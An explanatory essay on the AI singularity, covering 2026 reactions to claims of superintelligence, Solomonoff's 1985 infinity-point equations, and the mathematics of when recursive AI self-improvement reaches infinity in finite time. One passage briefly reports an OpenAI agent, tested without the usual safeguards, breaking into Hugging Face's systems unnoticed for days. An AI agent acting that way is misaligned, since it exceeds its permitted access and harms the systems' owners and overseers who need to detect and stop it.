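The next wave of declarations came in November, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release. *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026), from the Romanian outlet Ziua News, reports that Musk wrote on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, replied drily that superintelligence was here but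 a car that drives itself in all conditions was not. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that on the same day Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that future models could automate AI research. Wang was reacting to the same news as Musk, but he described self-improvement as still to come.

By then the word "singularity" had two main uses. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Silicon Valley's leaders use it to mean AI-driven change that is too fast for people to keep up with. The other use is Good's intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) writes that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about this explosion, but he doubts that it is the right question to argue about.

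### The replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used Altman's own timetable to dispute his claim. TechCentral (2026) reports that when asked whether the singularity had arrived, Russell said, "No, and nor does Altman". A month before the podcast, Altman had said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If the singularity requires machines to take over research, it would come at least 20 months after Altman announced it. Russell's reply counts against the claim that the explosion has begun, but not against the gradual change described in the 2025 essay.

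Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Vinge would have agreed, since he thought that fast progress without superhuman minds would bring only the glut of riches. But Yampolskiy's objection is partly about vocabulary, because Clark defines the singularity as rapid progress driven by AI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions himself and found that the world met none of them. People have not merged with computers, there is no age of abundance, and companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again. The hiring is relevant to Vinge's prediction of mass unemployment, but it is weak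 evidence about AI's ability to do research, because machines could outdo scientists while firms still needed people for other work.

Marcus also denied that AI is beyond human control. People can still switch it off, he wrote, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test that a person had started without the usual safeguards. But people will only switch off a system if they know they need to. The break-in ran over a weekend in mid-July, and OpenAI did not identify its own agent as the source until days after Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July.

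To test whether AI met Good's definition, Marcus used ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They include writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. By his count, AI could do at most two of them in July 2026. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude found with Alpöge's guidance, has since shown that AI can make discoveries of the highest rank, at least in mathematics. Marcus is probably still right that no machine surpasses people at everything, but a machine that was better than people only at designing AI could still start an intelligence explosion.

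Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney are among the critics of the self-improvement loop itself. They point out that a model never changes its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while it is working, and that people start every round of training. This rules out a machine that rewrites itself while it is working. But Good's machine could improve by designing successors, and a person who only had to start each round of training would hardly slow it down.

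Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current systems but thinks they cannot keep learning. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing today's AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He added that people might not notice crossing into the singularity.

### What would show that a threshold has been crossed

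Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African investor and writer, told TechCentral that the test for the singularity is whether AI designs and writes its own successor, with people playing only a minor part. He thinks this has begun. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand whom TechCentral also interviewed, accepts the test but would not say confidently that AI has passed it.

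The best-known figure supporting Sidley's view is that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its own software. This falls short of the test, because designing a new model also means choosing its architecture, training data and evaluation methods. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint. Compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions, have helped programmers write better compilers for decades. The important measure is how much of the work still depends on people.

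A laboratory could measure directly how close machines are to the threshold for AI research, the point at which people no longer add anything. It could give two groups the same computing power and the same starting model, with human researchers in one group and only AI systems in the other. If the AI group regularly produced an equally good successor in the same time, machines would have crossed the threshold. Otherwise, a smaller difference between the groups would mean that machines were closer to it. Showing that an intelligence explosion was under way would take further evidence that each new generation of machines speeds up the next.

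Outsiders would probably hear about such a result late. Rosman expects no clear threshold and notes that the companies will at first hold most of the evidence. The 80 percent figure is public only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

### Can anyone observe a horizon?

Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who falls in will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and can never return, yet everything seems the same as before. This is accurate for a large enough black hole. But a traveller who knows the black hole's mass can calculate where the horizon is. For the one at the centre of the Milky Way, it is about 12 million kilometres from the centre. Nobody has such a formula for AI, so the comparison explains why people might not notice the singularity but doesn't help them locate it.

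Writers on the singularity tend to confuse two properties of an event horizon. Kurzweil uses the fact that nobody outside can see in when he compares the singularity to a limit on prediction, whereas Bostrom uses the fact that nobody inside can get out.

If the singularity is a limit on prediction, it would show up in forecasters' records. Suppose people write detailed five-year forecasts every year. If those made before 2026 mostly proved accurate and those made from 2026 onwards did no better than guesses, a prediction horizon of about five years would have appeared. Nobody could confirm this until 2031, so the neuroscientist Anil Seth is right that people could identify the singularity, in this sense, only in hindsight. He also warned Live Science's readers not to trust the feeling of being at a critical point, because an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from anywhere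 on it.

A point of no return is harder to detect. A successful halt to AI development would show that people had not yet passed it, but a failed attempt might only show that they had not tried hard enough. Marcus thinks people could stop and that the main obstacle is greed. Vinge thought that competition would defeat any ban, because whoever obeyed it would lose the advantage to someone else. More than 1,100 researchers at AI companies took a position between these in July 2026, when they asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development in case it became necessary. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If that is true, the obstacle is how companies and governments deal with one another, and an agreement between them could still remove it.

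### Claims without a test

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, observes that if the singularity is gradual, as Altman describes it, people could treat each new AI ability as another sign that it has arrived. A quiet year would confirm Altman's claim as well as a year of dramatic change would, because the change is supposed to feel normal. A claim that nothing could count against has very little content. Altman could fix this by naming something that would happen only if the singularity had arrived, such as AI producing a better model than OpenAI's researchers can.

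Older forecasts were easier to prove wrong. Good's date turned out to be wrong, and Vinge's will be too if no greater-than-human intelligence exists by the end of 2030. Clark's forecast is somewhere in between. He expects the whole of science to speed up in the coming years, which could turn out to be false, but he gave no measure or deadline. If progress disappoints in 2030, he could still say that the singularity is in its early stages.

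Sceptics should also name a test that could prove them wrong. Without one, they can answer every new result with "not yet" for ever, and Seth notes that people have kept changing their minds about what would convince them that a machine is intelligent. Marcus, at least, has made claims that can be tested. He listed ten tasks in advance, and he says that if people ever remember a single moment as the singularity, it will not come in this decade.

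## The infinity point in Solomonoff's 1985 model

Good and Vinge described an event but no infinity. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 paper includes both and connects them with equations. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls it arguably the first formal model of the singularity.

Solomonoff took part in the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. He then spent most of his career working independently on how machines could learn by estimating probabilities. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, his widow, Grace Solomonoff (2026), describes the infinity point as an early version of the singularity that Kurzweil later made popular. Her description fits the technological upheaval Solomonoff forecast, but not the infinity point itself, because growth in Kurzweil's forecast stays finite at every date.

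### Seven milestones

Solomonoff divided the history of AI, past and future, into seven milestones.

| Milestone | Content | His timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth workshop | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, creative problems included | 1 to 50 years after 1985, most likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
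| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine about as good as a person at solving problems in its own fields, presumably mathematics, science and industry | A few years after C and D |
| F | Machines with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | Machines with many times that capacity | From the equations below |

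Solomonoff thought the general theory was the bottleneck, because too few people were working on it and commercial projects were luring good students away. Hall, looking back about 25 years later, predicted that people would build working AI by trial and error before they had a theory of it, just as engineers built steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the basic principles of thermodynamics. Hall was right, because today's language models can read almost any English text, though nobody has a theory that predicts from a model's design what it will be able to do.

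After milestone E, progress depends mainly on hardware. Training the first machine is expensive, but copying its memory into another machine costs little. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative people drive advances in computer science, so ten thousand copies would roughly match them. Hall agrees that milestones E, F and G depend mostly on processing power, but suspects that self-sustaining progress requires something closer to a research community than to a single mind. If so, the important threshold is nearer to F than to E.

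### Two equations

The model begins at t = 0, when machines of human ability exist and people start buying them as researchers. The variable c is the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending, scaled so that R = 1 would buy machines equal to the whole human community in one year at the starting price.

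The spending equation is dc/dt = Rx, which means that the community grows by as many machines as the money buys.

The progress equation is d(ln x)/dt = Ac, which means that computing improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff estimated that human researchers alone doubled computing power per dollar every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Once machines have doubled the size of the research community, computing power per dollar doubles every two years.

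The model's conclusion depends most on this assumption. It implies that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement, no matter how many improvements they have already found. If ideas get harder to find, the feedback is weaker.

The two equations combine into one. The progress equation can also be written dx/dt = Acx. Dividing it by the spending equation cancels x and leaves dx/dc = Ac/R. Since x is 1 when c is 1, it follows that x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this into the spending equation gives

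dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The easiest case to solve is R = A/2, or about 0.087. The constant terms cancel, leaving dc/dt = Ac²/2, which is hyperbolic growth. The solution, c = 1/(1 − At/2), becomes infinite at t = 2/A, about 11.5 years after the start. The community first doubles after 5.8 years, then after another 2.9, then 1.4, and so on.

For other rates of spending, Solomonoff gave infinity points at 4.62 years (R = 1), 11.11 years (R = 0.1) and 21.51 years (R = 0.01). Integrating the equation directly gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his figures are each about a tenth of a year too long, which does not affect the argument.

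If R is zero, nobody buys machines, c stays at 1 and computing power per dollar keeps doubling every four years, with no infinity point. Any positive R produces one, however small. A thousandth of the R = 1 budget delays it only to about year 34. Each tenfold cut in the budget adds at most about 13 years, because in that time human researchers alone would make computing ten times cheaper. The infinity point therefore comes from the form of the equations, and as long as R is positive, the size of the budget affects only when it occurs.

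### The last fourteen months

Solomonoff used R = 0.1 for his forecast. The table shows the course of that case, calculated from his equations.

| Size of community | Years since start | Time left to infinity point | Computing power per dollar | Current doubling time of computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 years | 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.7 years | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 14 months | 87 | 5 months |
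| 100 | 10.9 | 6 weeks | 8,700 | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 4 days | 870,000 | 35 hours |

Milestone F is the second row, where the machines match the human community and double the total. Solomonoff took a hundredfold community as milestone G, which puts G in the fourth row. The near-term event that people call the singularity falls between those two rows, depending on how much change one requires. Both milestones and the singularity come before the infinity point.

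Milestone G comes only six weeks before the infinity point, but the two ideas differ in kind. Milestone G is a state of the world in which research capacity equals that of about a million people, and anyone alive at the time could look for its effects. The infinity point is the date after which the formula has no value. Nobody could observe it, because no community can contain infinitely many researchers.

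Solomonoff expected the equations to fail before the infinity point. He considered their critical assumption to be that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. Past falls had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He saw enough new technologies coming to cut costs by several more orders of magnitude. Beyond that, he wrote, the assumption rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

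In the model, even Solomonoff's forecast that the community would grow a hundredfold requires computing to become 8,700 times cheaper in 11 years. If the equations failed a year before the infinity point, the community would be only about 12 times its original size.

The community could still grow a hundredfold, but later. Suppose the feedback stops once the community has grown tenfold, and computing power per dollar then keeps doubling steadily every five months. The community reaches a hundredfold about half a year after the date when it would have become infinite. If computing instead stops getting cheaper at the tenfold mark, the same yearly budget still buys enough machines to reach a hundredfold in a little over ten more years. Milestone G therefore requires machines that can do a researcher's job, but not infinite growth.

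Solomonoff tried to convey how such a community would affect everyone else. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear power, lasers and digital computers, and he asked readers to imagine all of these arriving in a single year. He hoped intelligent machines would help people cope by explaining each new technology and predicting the effects of policies. He thought people would be foolish to use a technology they could not understand even with such help.

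### "Four years, then two, then one"

Popular accounts usually reduce the model to a series of halvings. The time needed to double computing power falls from four years to two, then one, then six months, and so on, for a total of eight years. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument has this form, starting from two years, and Hall explains Solomonoff's model in much the same way.

The series illustrates the feedback reasonably well, but it simplifies the equations. It implies that each doubling of computing power doubles the speed of every researcher at once. In Solomonoff's model, cheaper computing only increases the number of new machines that a dollar buys, and older machines do not change. The community therefore grows more slowly than computing power per dollar. When R = A/2, x equals c², so computing power per dollar must quadruple before the community doubles. Its successive doublings then take 3.4,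 2.4, 1.7 and 1.2 years, each about 71 percent as long as the one before, rather than half as long. The series still has a finite sum, but the infinity point comes after 11.5 years instead of eight.

Hall argues that the model uses infinite physical resources in a finite time, because each ever-shorter round requires the same outlay on machinery. This is true of the simple series, but in the 1985 equations spending is fixed per year, so the whole 11-year programme costs about $110 million. The equations instead require a dollar to buy an impossible amount of computing power.

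Hall's other objection does apply to the equations. Faster designers would still have to wait for people or machines to build chip factories, transport raw materials and install the finished computers. Any of these steps could become a bottleneck.

Hall proposed a forecast without an infinity point. For about 15 years, the American semiconductor industry had spent about 28 percent of its roughly constant revenue on equipment and research, while computing power per dollar grew faster than exponentially. The curve Hall fitted has a steadily rising growth rate but is finite at every date. Hall expected such growth to spread to manufacturing and then to the whole economy, which would grow by 70 to 100 percent a year, probably from the 2030s or 2040s. That would be a singularity by almost any standard, even without an infinity point.

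### The calendar and the price of computing

To date the starting point, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. A community of ten thousand such machines would then have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in 40 years, so the community would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year would then buy a tenth of a community each year, giving R = 0.1. The infinity point would come eleven years later, in about 2036.

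Solomonoff's predicted price for 2025, $10,000 per machine, was about right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the 2025 price of Nvidia's H100 chip at $26,000. The chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in AI. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) reports that estimates of the brain's capacity are consistently between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. On those figures, the chips needed to match one brain would cost between $26,000 and $260,000. Hall's lower estimate of 10¹⁴ would reduce the cost to about $2,600, so Solomonoff's figure falls within the range of these estimates.

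Solomonoff reached this result through two large errors that cancelled out. On Hall's curve, the cost of computing fell by a factor of 152,000 between 1985 and about 2011, whereas Solomonoff's assumption that it would halve every four years would have made computing only about 90 times cheaper. The same curve implies that even Hall's lower estimate of the brain's computing power would have cost around $400 billion to match in 1985, roughly 40,000 times Solomonoff's guess.

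Solomonoff suspected part of this. In an afterthought printed with the paper, he wrote that his hardware estimate might be 3 to 10 times too low, which would delay the start by 6 to 13 years at his assumed rate of progress. He added that his estimate of the machine size needed to match the whole community was probably too high by at least the same factor. Scientists share ideas through speech, which carries little information, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail. A machine with n times the capacity might therefore do much more than n times the science. His equations leave out this effect, which would have strengthened the feedback.

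Computing is still improving faster than Solomonoff assumed. Epoch AI found that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. With that rate and R = 0.1, the infinity point comes about six years after the start, in 2031.

The budget was Solomonoff's worst guess. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion spent on AI chips in 2025, nearly 20,000 times his $10 million. If all this money had bought machine researchers from the beginning of 2025, the equations would have reached infinity in under five months, even with the largest of the brain estimates.

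This did not happen, because a chip with the raw speed of a brain cannot do a computer scientist's work on speed alone. Companies also use most of their chips for other work, such as answering customers' questions. Lower hardware prices alone therefore cannot start the growth in Solomonoff's model, which also requires milestone E.

The progress equation links the number of researchers to the speed at which computing improves, so it can also be checked directly. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. By the estimates that Hutter cites, that equals between 150,000 and 1.5 million brains, or 15 to 150 times Solomonoff's community of ten thousand. If they were all working as computer scientists, computing power per dollar should double at least every three months. The actual doubling time is 1.7 years, which is no shorter than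 the average of about 1.5 years that Hall's curve gives for 1985 to 2011, when people did the research. The growth rate is also not rising as Hall expected. Hall's curve implies an average of 70 percent a year between 2013 and 2026, above Epoch AI's uncertainty range of 36 to 66 percent.

This is evidence that machine researchers had not sped up hardware by the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's price series stops. It is weak evidence about 2026, since engineers designed the chips on sale in 2025 well before AI systems could do much research. The prices also include Nvidia's high profit margins, so they reflect pricing as well as engineering.

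Software has improved faster. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls each year to between a fifth and a tenth of what it was. A dollar buys twice as much of the same performance roughly every four to five months. Solomonoff's x counts only hardware, but a buyer of machine researchers would benefit from both kinds of progress. If x doubled this fast from the start, the infinity point would come in about two years at his rate of spending. That probably overstates the effect, because the measure tracks the cost of matching an old result. Gundlach and colleagues also note that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models.

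### Speed without intelligence

Chalmers separates two processes that writers often treat as one. He credits Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, in which faster computers run faster designers, and Good with the argument for an intelligence explosion. He adds in a footnote that Solomonoff also discusses a "population explosion" of AI researchers. That term fits the 1985 equations better than "speed explosion" does, since c grows when people buy more machines.

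Either process could happen without the other. Machines might become much faster without becoming more intelligent, or much more intelligent while each generation took as long to build as the last. Chalmers also combines the two in an example where each machine takes two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Infinitely many generations then fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level.

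The infinity point in this example comes entirely from speed. Without the gain in speed, intelligence would rise by 10 percent every two calendar years, ordinary exponential growth. With it, the tenth successor appears about a day and a half before the infinity point, a thousand times faster than the original machine but only 2.6 times as intelligent. If physical limits stopped the process there, as they would have to at some stage, the result would be a very large gain in speed and a modest gain in intelligence.

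How much speed alone would achieve is disputed. Hall imagines a thousand AI systems, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person. They would look like a superhuman intellect, but in principle they could understand only what people would have understood given enough centuries. This is true if the machines think just as people do, though doing centuries of research in a few months would still transform human affairs.

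Hutter doubts that extra speed always helps. Someone who thinks faster while the surroundings stay the same has more time to consider each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of thought. To a chemist who thought a thousand times faster, each reaction would seem to take a thousand times longer. A mathematician needs fewer outside results and would be held back much less. Faster thinking should therefore speed up some kinds of research far more than others.

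### Who would see an explosion?

Hutter uses "singularity" to mean infinite change in finite time. He therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion, which only has to go far beyond the human level, from an "intelligence singularity", where intelligence becomes infinite. He then asks whether anyone would notice either one. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world, with biological people watching from outside.

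If faster computers speed up the programs and their simulated world equally, the insiders notice no change unless they can see the outside world, which then appears to slow down. If the speed-up is hyperbolic, they live through an endless future before the outsiders' clocks reach the infinity point, and the outside world seems to them to slow to a stop. If the extra computing power goes into adding inhabitants instead, each one stays as intelligent as before. The society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no guarantee that this continues without limit.

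Outsiders would see the activity speed up. They could record it and play it back slowly, falling further behind, until their equipment could no longer keep up. Hutter adds that a very advanced society would probably compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. The outsiders might therefore see what seemed to be a curious physical process, with no sign of intelligence.

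This describes an "inward" explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers. In an "outward" explosion, the programs turn more and more matter into computers, and the outsiders compete with them for resources. The outsiders would notice this, but Hutter thinks they would probably lose and could at best flee for a time. They would not see intelligence become infinite in either case.

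Solomonoff's model similarly looks different from inside and outside the research community. If one measures time by the amount of research done, computing power per dollar grows exponentially forever, doubling with every four years' worth of work by a community of the original size. The infinity point appears only on the outsiders' calendar, because the growing community does more and more of that work each year.

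Hutter's argument that outsiders would lose track is convincing for a sealed simulation, but much less so for the machines Solomonoff had in mind, which work for people and produce things that people use. A buyer can measure a chip's speed and compare its price with last year's without understanding how the chip was designed. Outsiders could follow an explosion of this kind through x, the computing power that a dollar buys, as long as they could still buy the computers those machines produced.

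## When growth reaches infinity at a finite date

Solomonoff's and Kurzweil's equations both describe computers that help to improve computers, but Solomonoff's have an infinity point for any positive budget and Kurzweil's have none. They differ in how strongly growth speeds up as the level rises. A single integral determines whether a growth rule reaches infinity at a finite date.

### The integral test

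Suppose a quantity A grows by the rule dA/dt = f(A), so that its speed depends only on the level it has reached. A small climb from A to A + dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a walker who covers two metres a second needs five seconds for ten metres. Adding up these times from the starting level, A₀, gives the time A needs to pass every finite level:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), with A running from A₀ to infinity.

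If the total is finite, t* is the infinity point; otherwise, A stays finite at every date. The test also requires f to be positive all the way up, because growth stops at any level where f is zero.

Mathematicians call this the Osgood criterion. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) apply it to AI and give a bound that doesn't require knowing f exactly. If A always grows at least as fast as kA^p, with a feedback exponent p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than time A₀^(1−p)/(k(p−1)). If A never grows faster than kA, it has no infinity point.

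Three rules show how the test works. Time is in years, k is 1 and "log" means the natural logarithm.

With f = A, growth is exponential, and the time needed to rise from 1 to any level A is log A. This time increases without limit as A rises, so there is no infinity point.

With f = A^1.1, the time needed to grow from 1 to A is 10(1 − A^−0.1) years. This approaches 10 as A increases, so A becomes infinite at t = 10. The first doubling takes 0.67 years, and each later one takes about 93 percent as long as the one before.

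With f = A log A, A has to start above 1, because log 1 is zero and growth would never begin. The time A takes to grow from A₀ is log(log A) − log(log A₀), which increases extremely slowly as A rises, but without limit. A therefore grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date.

| Level | Years needed if f = A, starting from 1 | Years needed if f = A^1.1, starting from 1 | Years needed if f = A log A, starting from 2 |
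|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 10¹² | 27.6 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| Infinity | never | 10 | never |

The quantity in the last column never becomes infinite, but it reaches 10¹⁰⁰ more than four years before the A^1.1 quantity, which does. At year 10 it has 6,631 digits. The A^1.1 quantity does not overtake it until far less than a billionth of a second before the infinity point, because log A is larger than A^0.1 for every level between about 3 and 3 × 10¹⁵. Whether a rule leads to infinity depends on how f behaves at arbitrarily high levels, so someone who measured growth only up to a trillion would rank these two rules in the wrong order.

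In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) regrets that no single function marks the border between rules with an infinity point and rules without one. Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that A log A produces no infinity point, and neither does the slightly faster A log A log(log A), nor any longer product of the same kind. But raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces an infinity point. With f = A(log A)², for example, a quantity that starts at 2 becomes infinite after about 1.4 years.

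Ord shows that the A log A rule could arise if each of A researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because everyone benefits a little from having more colleagues. He admits that the range of such rules is narrow, and that growth would fall outside it if ideas became even slightly harder to find. But in a model where improvements take time to feed back, growth of this kind becomes the normal case.

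### Type I and Type II

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of faster-than-exponential growth. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

The percentage growth rate is f(A)/A. For f = A it is constant, so there is no explosion of either type. For f = A log A it is log A, which rises for ever, so the explosion is Type I. For f = A^1.1 it is A^0.1, so the explosion is Type II. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, give the general rule that a growth rate proportional to any positive power of the level leads to Type II. This rule does not cover f = A log A, because log A eventually grows more slowly than every positive power of A.

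A growth rate that rises and then settles at a higher level fits neither type. If AI raised economic growth from 3 percent a year to 30 percent and growth stayed at that rate, the economy would double every 2.6 years instead of every 23. In this classification, that is only faster exponential growth, although many people would call it a singularity.

Aghion and colleagues give a simple example of Type I. Machines do all the work of producing goods, so output is proportional to capital multiplied by the level of technology, and technology improves at a constant percentage rate. The growth rate of output then includes a term proportional to the level of technology, so it rises without limit. It is still finite at every date because technology improves at the same rate however much the economy produces. If more output also sped up technological progress, each would accelerate the other, and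 Type II would become possible.

In a footnote, they place Vinge under Type II and Kurzweil under Type I. They are right about Kurzweil but probably wrong about Vinge, who did not think a singularity had to involve an infinity.

### A fixed generation time

A rule such as dA/dt = A² implicitly assumes that every gain feeds back into further growth the instant it occurs. But a new AI system cannot help design its successor until it has been built. Ord calls the time each round of this feedback takes the "generation time", a term biologists use for the average age of parents when their children are born.

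He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Listeners hear a smooth howl because the steps are short, but the steps in AI research can take months or years.

Suppose A starts at 2 and grows by the rule dA/dt = A², with time in years. By the integral test, A becomes infinite after six months. If each round of improvement instead takes a year and adds A² all at once, A is still 2 after six months. It reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 at the end of the first four years, and after ten years it has 417 digits. Growth is still far faster than exponential, but A is finite at every date, so there is no infinity point.

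No rule of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date, however large the gains. Only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to a finite number. If each round added e^A instead of A², A would grow as a tower of exponentials, with another exponential added every year, but it would still be finite at any given date. Ord reaches the same conclusion for a continuous model in which growth today depends on the level of A one generation ago. During each generation, that earlier level is already known and finite, so A cannot reach infinity.

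Most writers instead measure the speed of progress by its doubling time, which can mislead. In the example with yearly rounds, A grows about 3.3 million times larger in the fifth year, an average doubling time of 17 days. By the tenth year the average is about 13 hours. The average approaches zero, but the hundreds of doublings in the tenth year all arrive in one jump, so none can speed up the next. A can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds of feedback happen before then, and a short average doubling time does not guarantee that.

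### When the rounds get shorter

An infinity point becomes possible again if each round takes less time than the one before. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the previous one, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Even if each round adds only one point to A, A becomes infinite at the end of the second year.

Ord turns this into a theorem. There is an infinity point if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and the gains add up to an infinite total, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

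Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks quickly enough. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total time has no limit, although the first million take about 14 years. If they take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on, the total is only 1.64 years. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec found this threshold in work on computers that design faster computers. There is an infinity point if the nth generation of machines works n² times as fast as the first, but not if it works n times as fast.

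Two examples in the same paper show how sharp the division is. In the first loop, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, yet there is no infinity point. The second loop does have one, although its nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is hardly any shorter, and adds only 1/n to A.

Ord uses the two loops to show that the generation time determines whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first loop starts at A = 1, it produces a 620-digit number in just over two years. The second takes about 100.6 years to reach its infinity point, and one year before that A has risen by only about 461. For a century, anyone living through both processes would find the first far more dramatic, even though it has no infinity point. The theorem therefore doesn't rank processes by how much they would change the world.

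### How short can a round get?

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that contribute to AI progress differ enormously in length. Replacing today's technique for printing the finest chip circuits would take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system better. An agent that improves only its scaffold, and not the model inside, will probably run out of improvements soon.

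Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the objection that the time needed to train a leading model could stop progress from accelerating, even after AI had taken over the research. The usual answer, given in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past. If they continue to do so, each generation of models could take less time than the last. This is a good reason to expect the generation time to fall, but an infinity point would require it to fall towards zero without ever reaching a minimum.

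Suppose that each round doubles A, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round is 10 percent shorter than the one before. If rounds can keep getting shorter without limit, their lengths add up to ten years, and A becomes infinite at that date. If no round can take less than one month, the rounds reach that minimum after 9.2 years, when A is about 17 million times its starting value. From then on A doubles once a month. At the ten-year mark it is still finite, at about 8.6 billion times its starting value, and it continues to double monthly.

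Ord considers the following sequence of phases plausible. Progress begins as an exponential at the speed of human research. It accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, then becomes exponential again at a much higher rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and the curve levels off. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, a minimum generation time would turn the acceleration into straight-line growth.

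A separate model supports the view that cycle length limits how fast growth can accelerate. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), each improvement feeds back into research after a delay. Burtsev divides the strength of this feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease. If it is above 1, a small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next. More research speeds up this growth only to a point, because the gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain grows at most 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers or chips a laboratory adds. Faster growth would require a shorter cycle or stronger feedback.

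These limits rule out infinite growth, but progress could still be fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of advances. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, since outsiders need these figures to judge how an explosion would develop.

### Steps that look like a smooth curve

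Years before Ord's paper, physicists encountered the same problem in runaway inflation. When prices rise quickly, people expect them to rise even faster and raise their own prices in advance. Earlier researchers had fitted double exponential curves to price records from seven countries, including Germany in the early 1920s. In *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou modeled a stronger feedback and treated time as continuous, which gave curves that reach infinity at a finite date.

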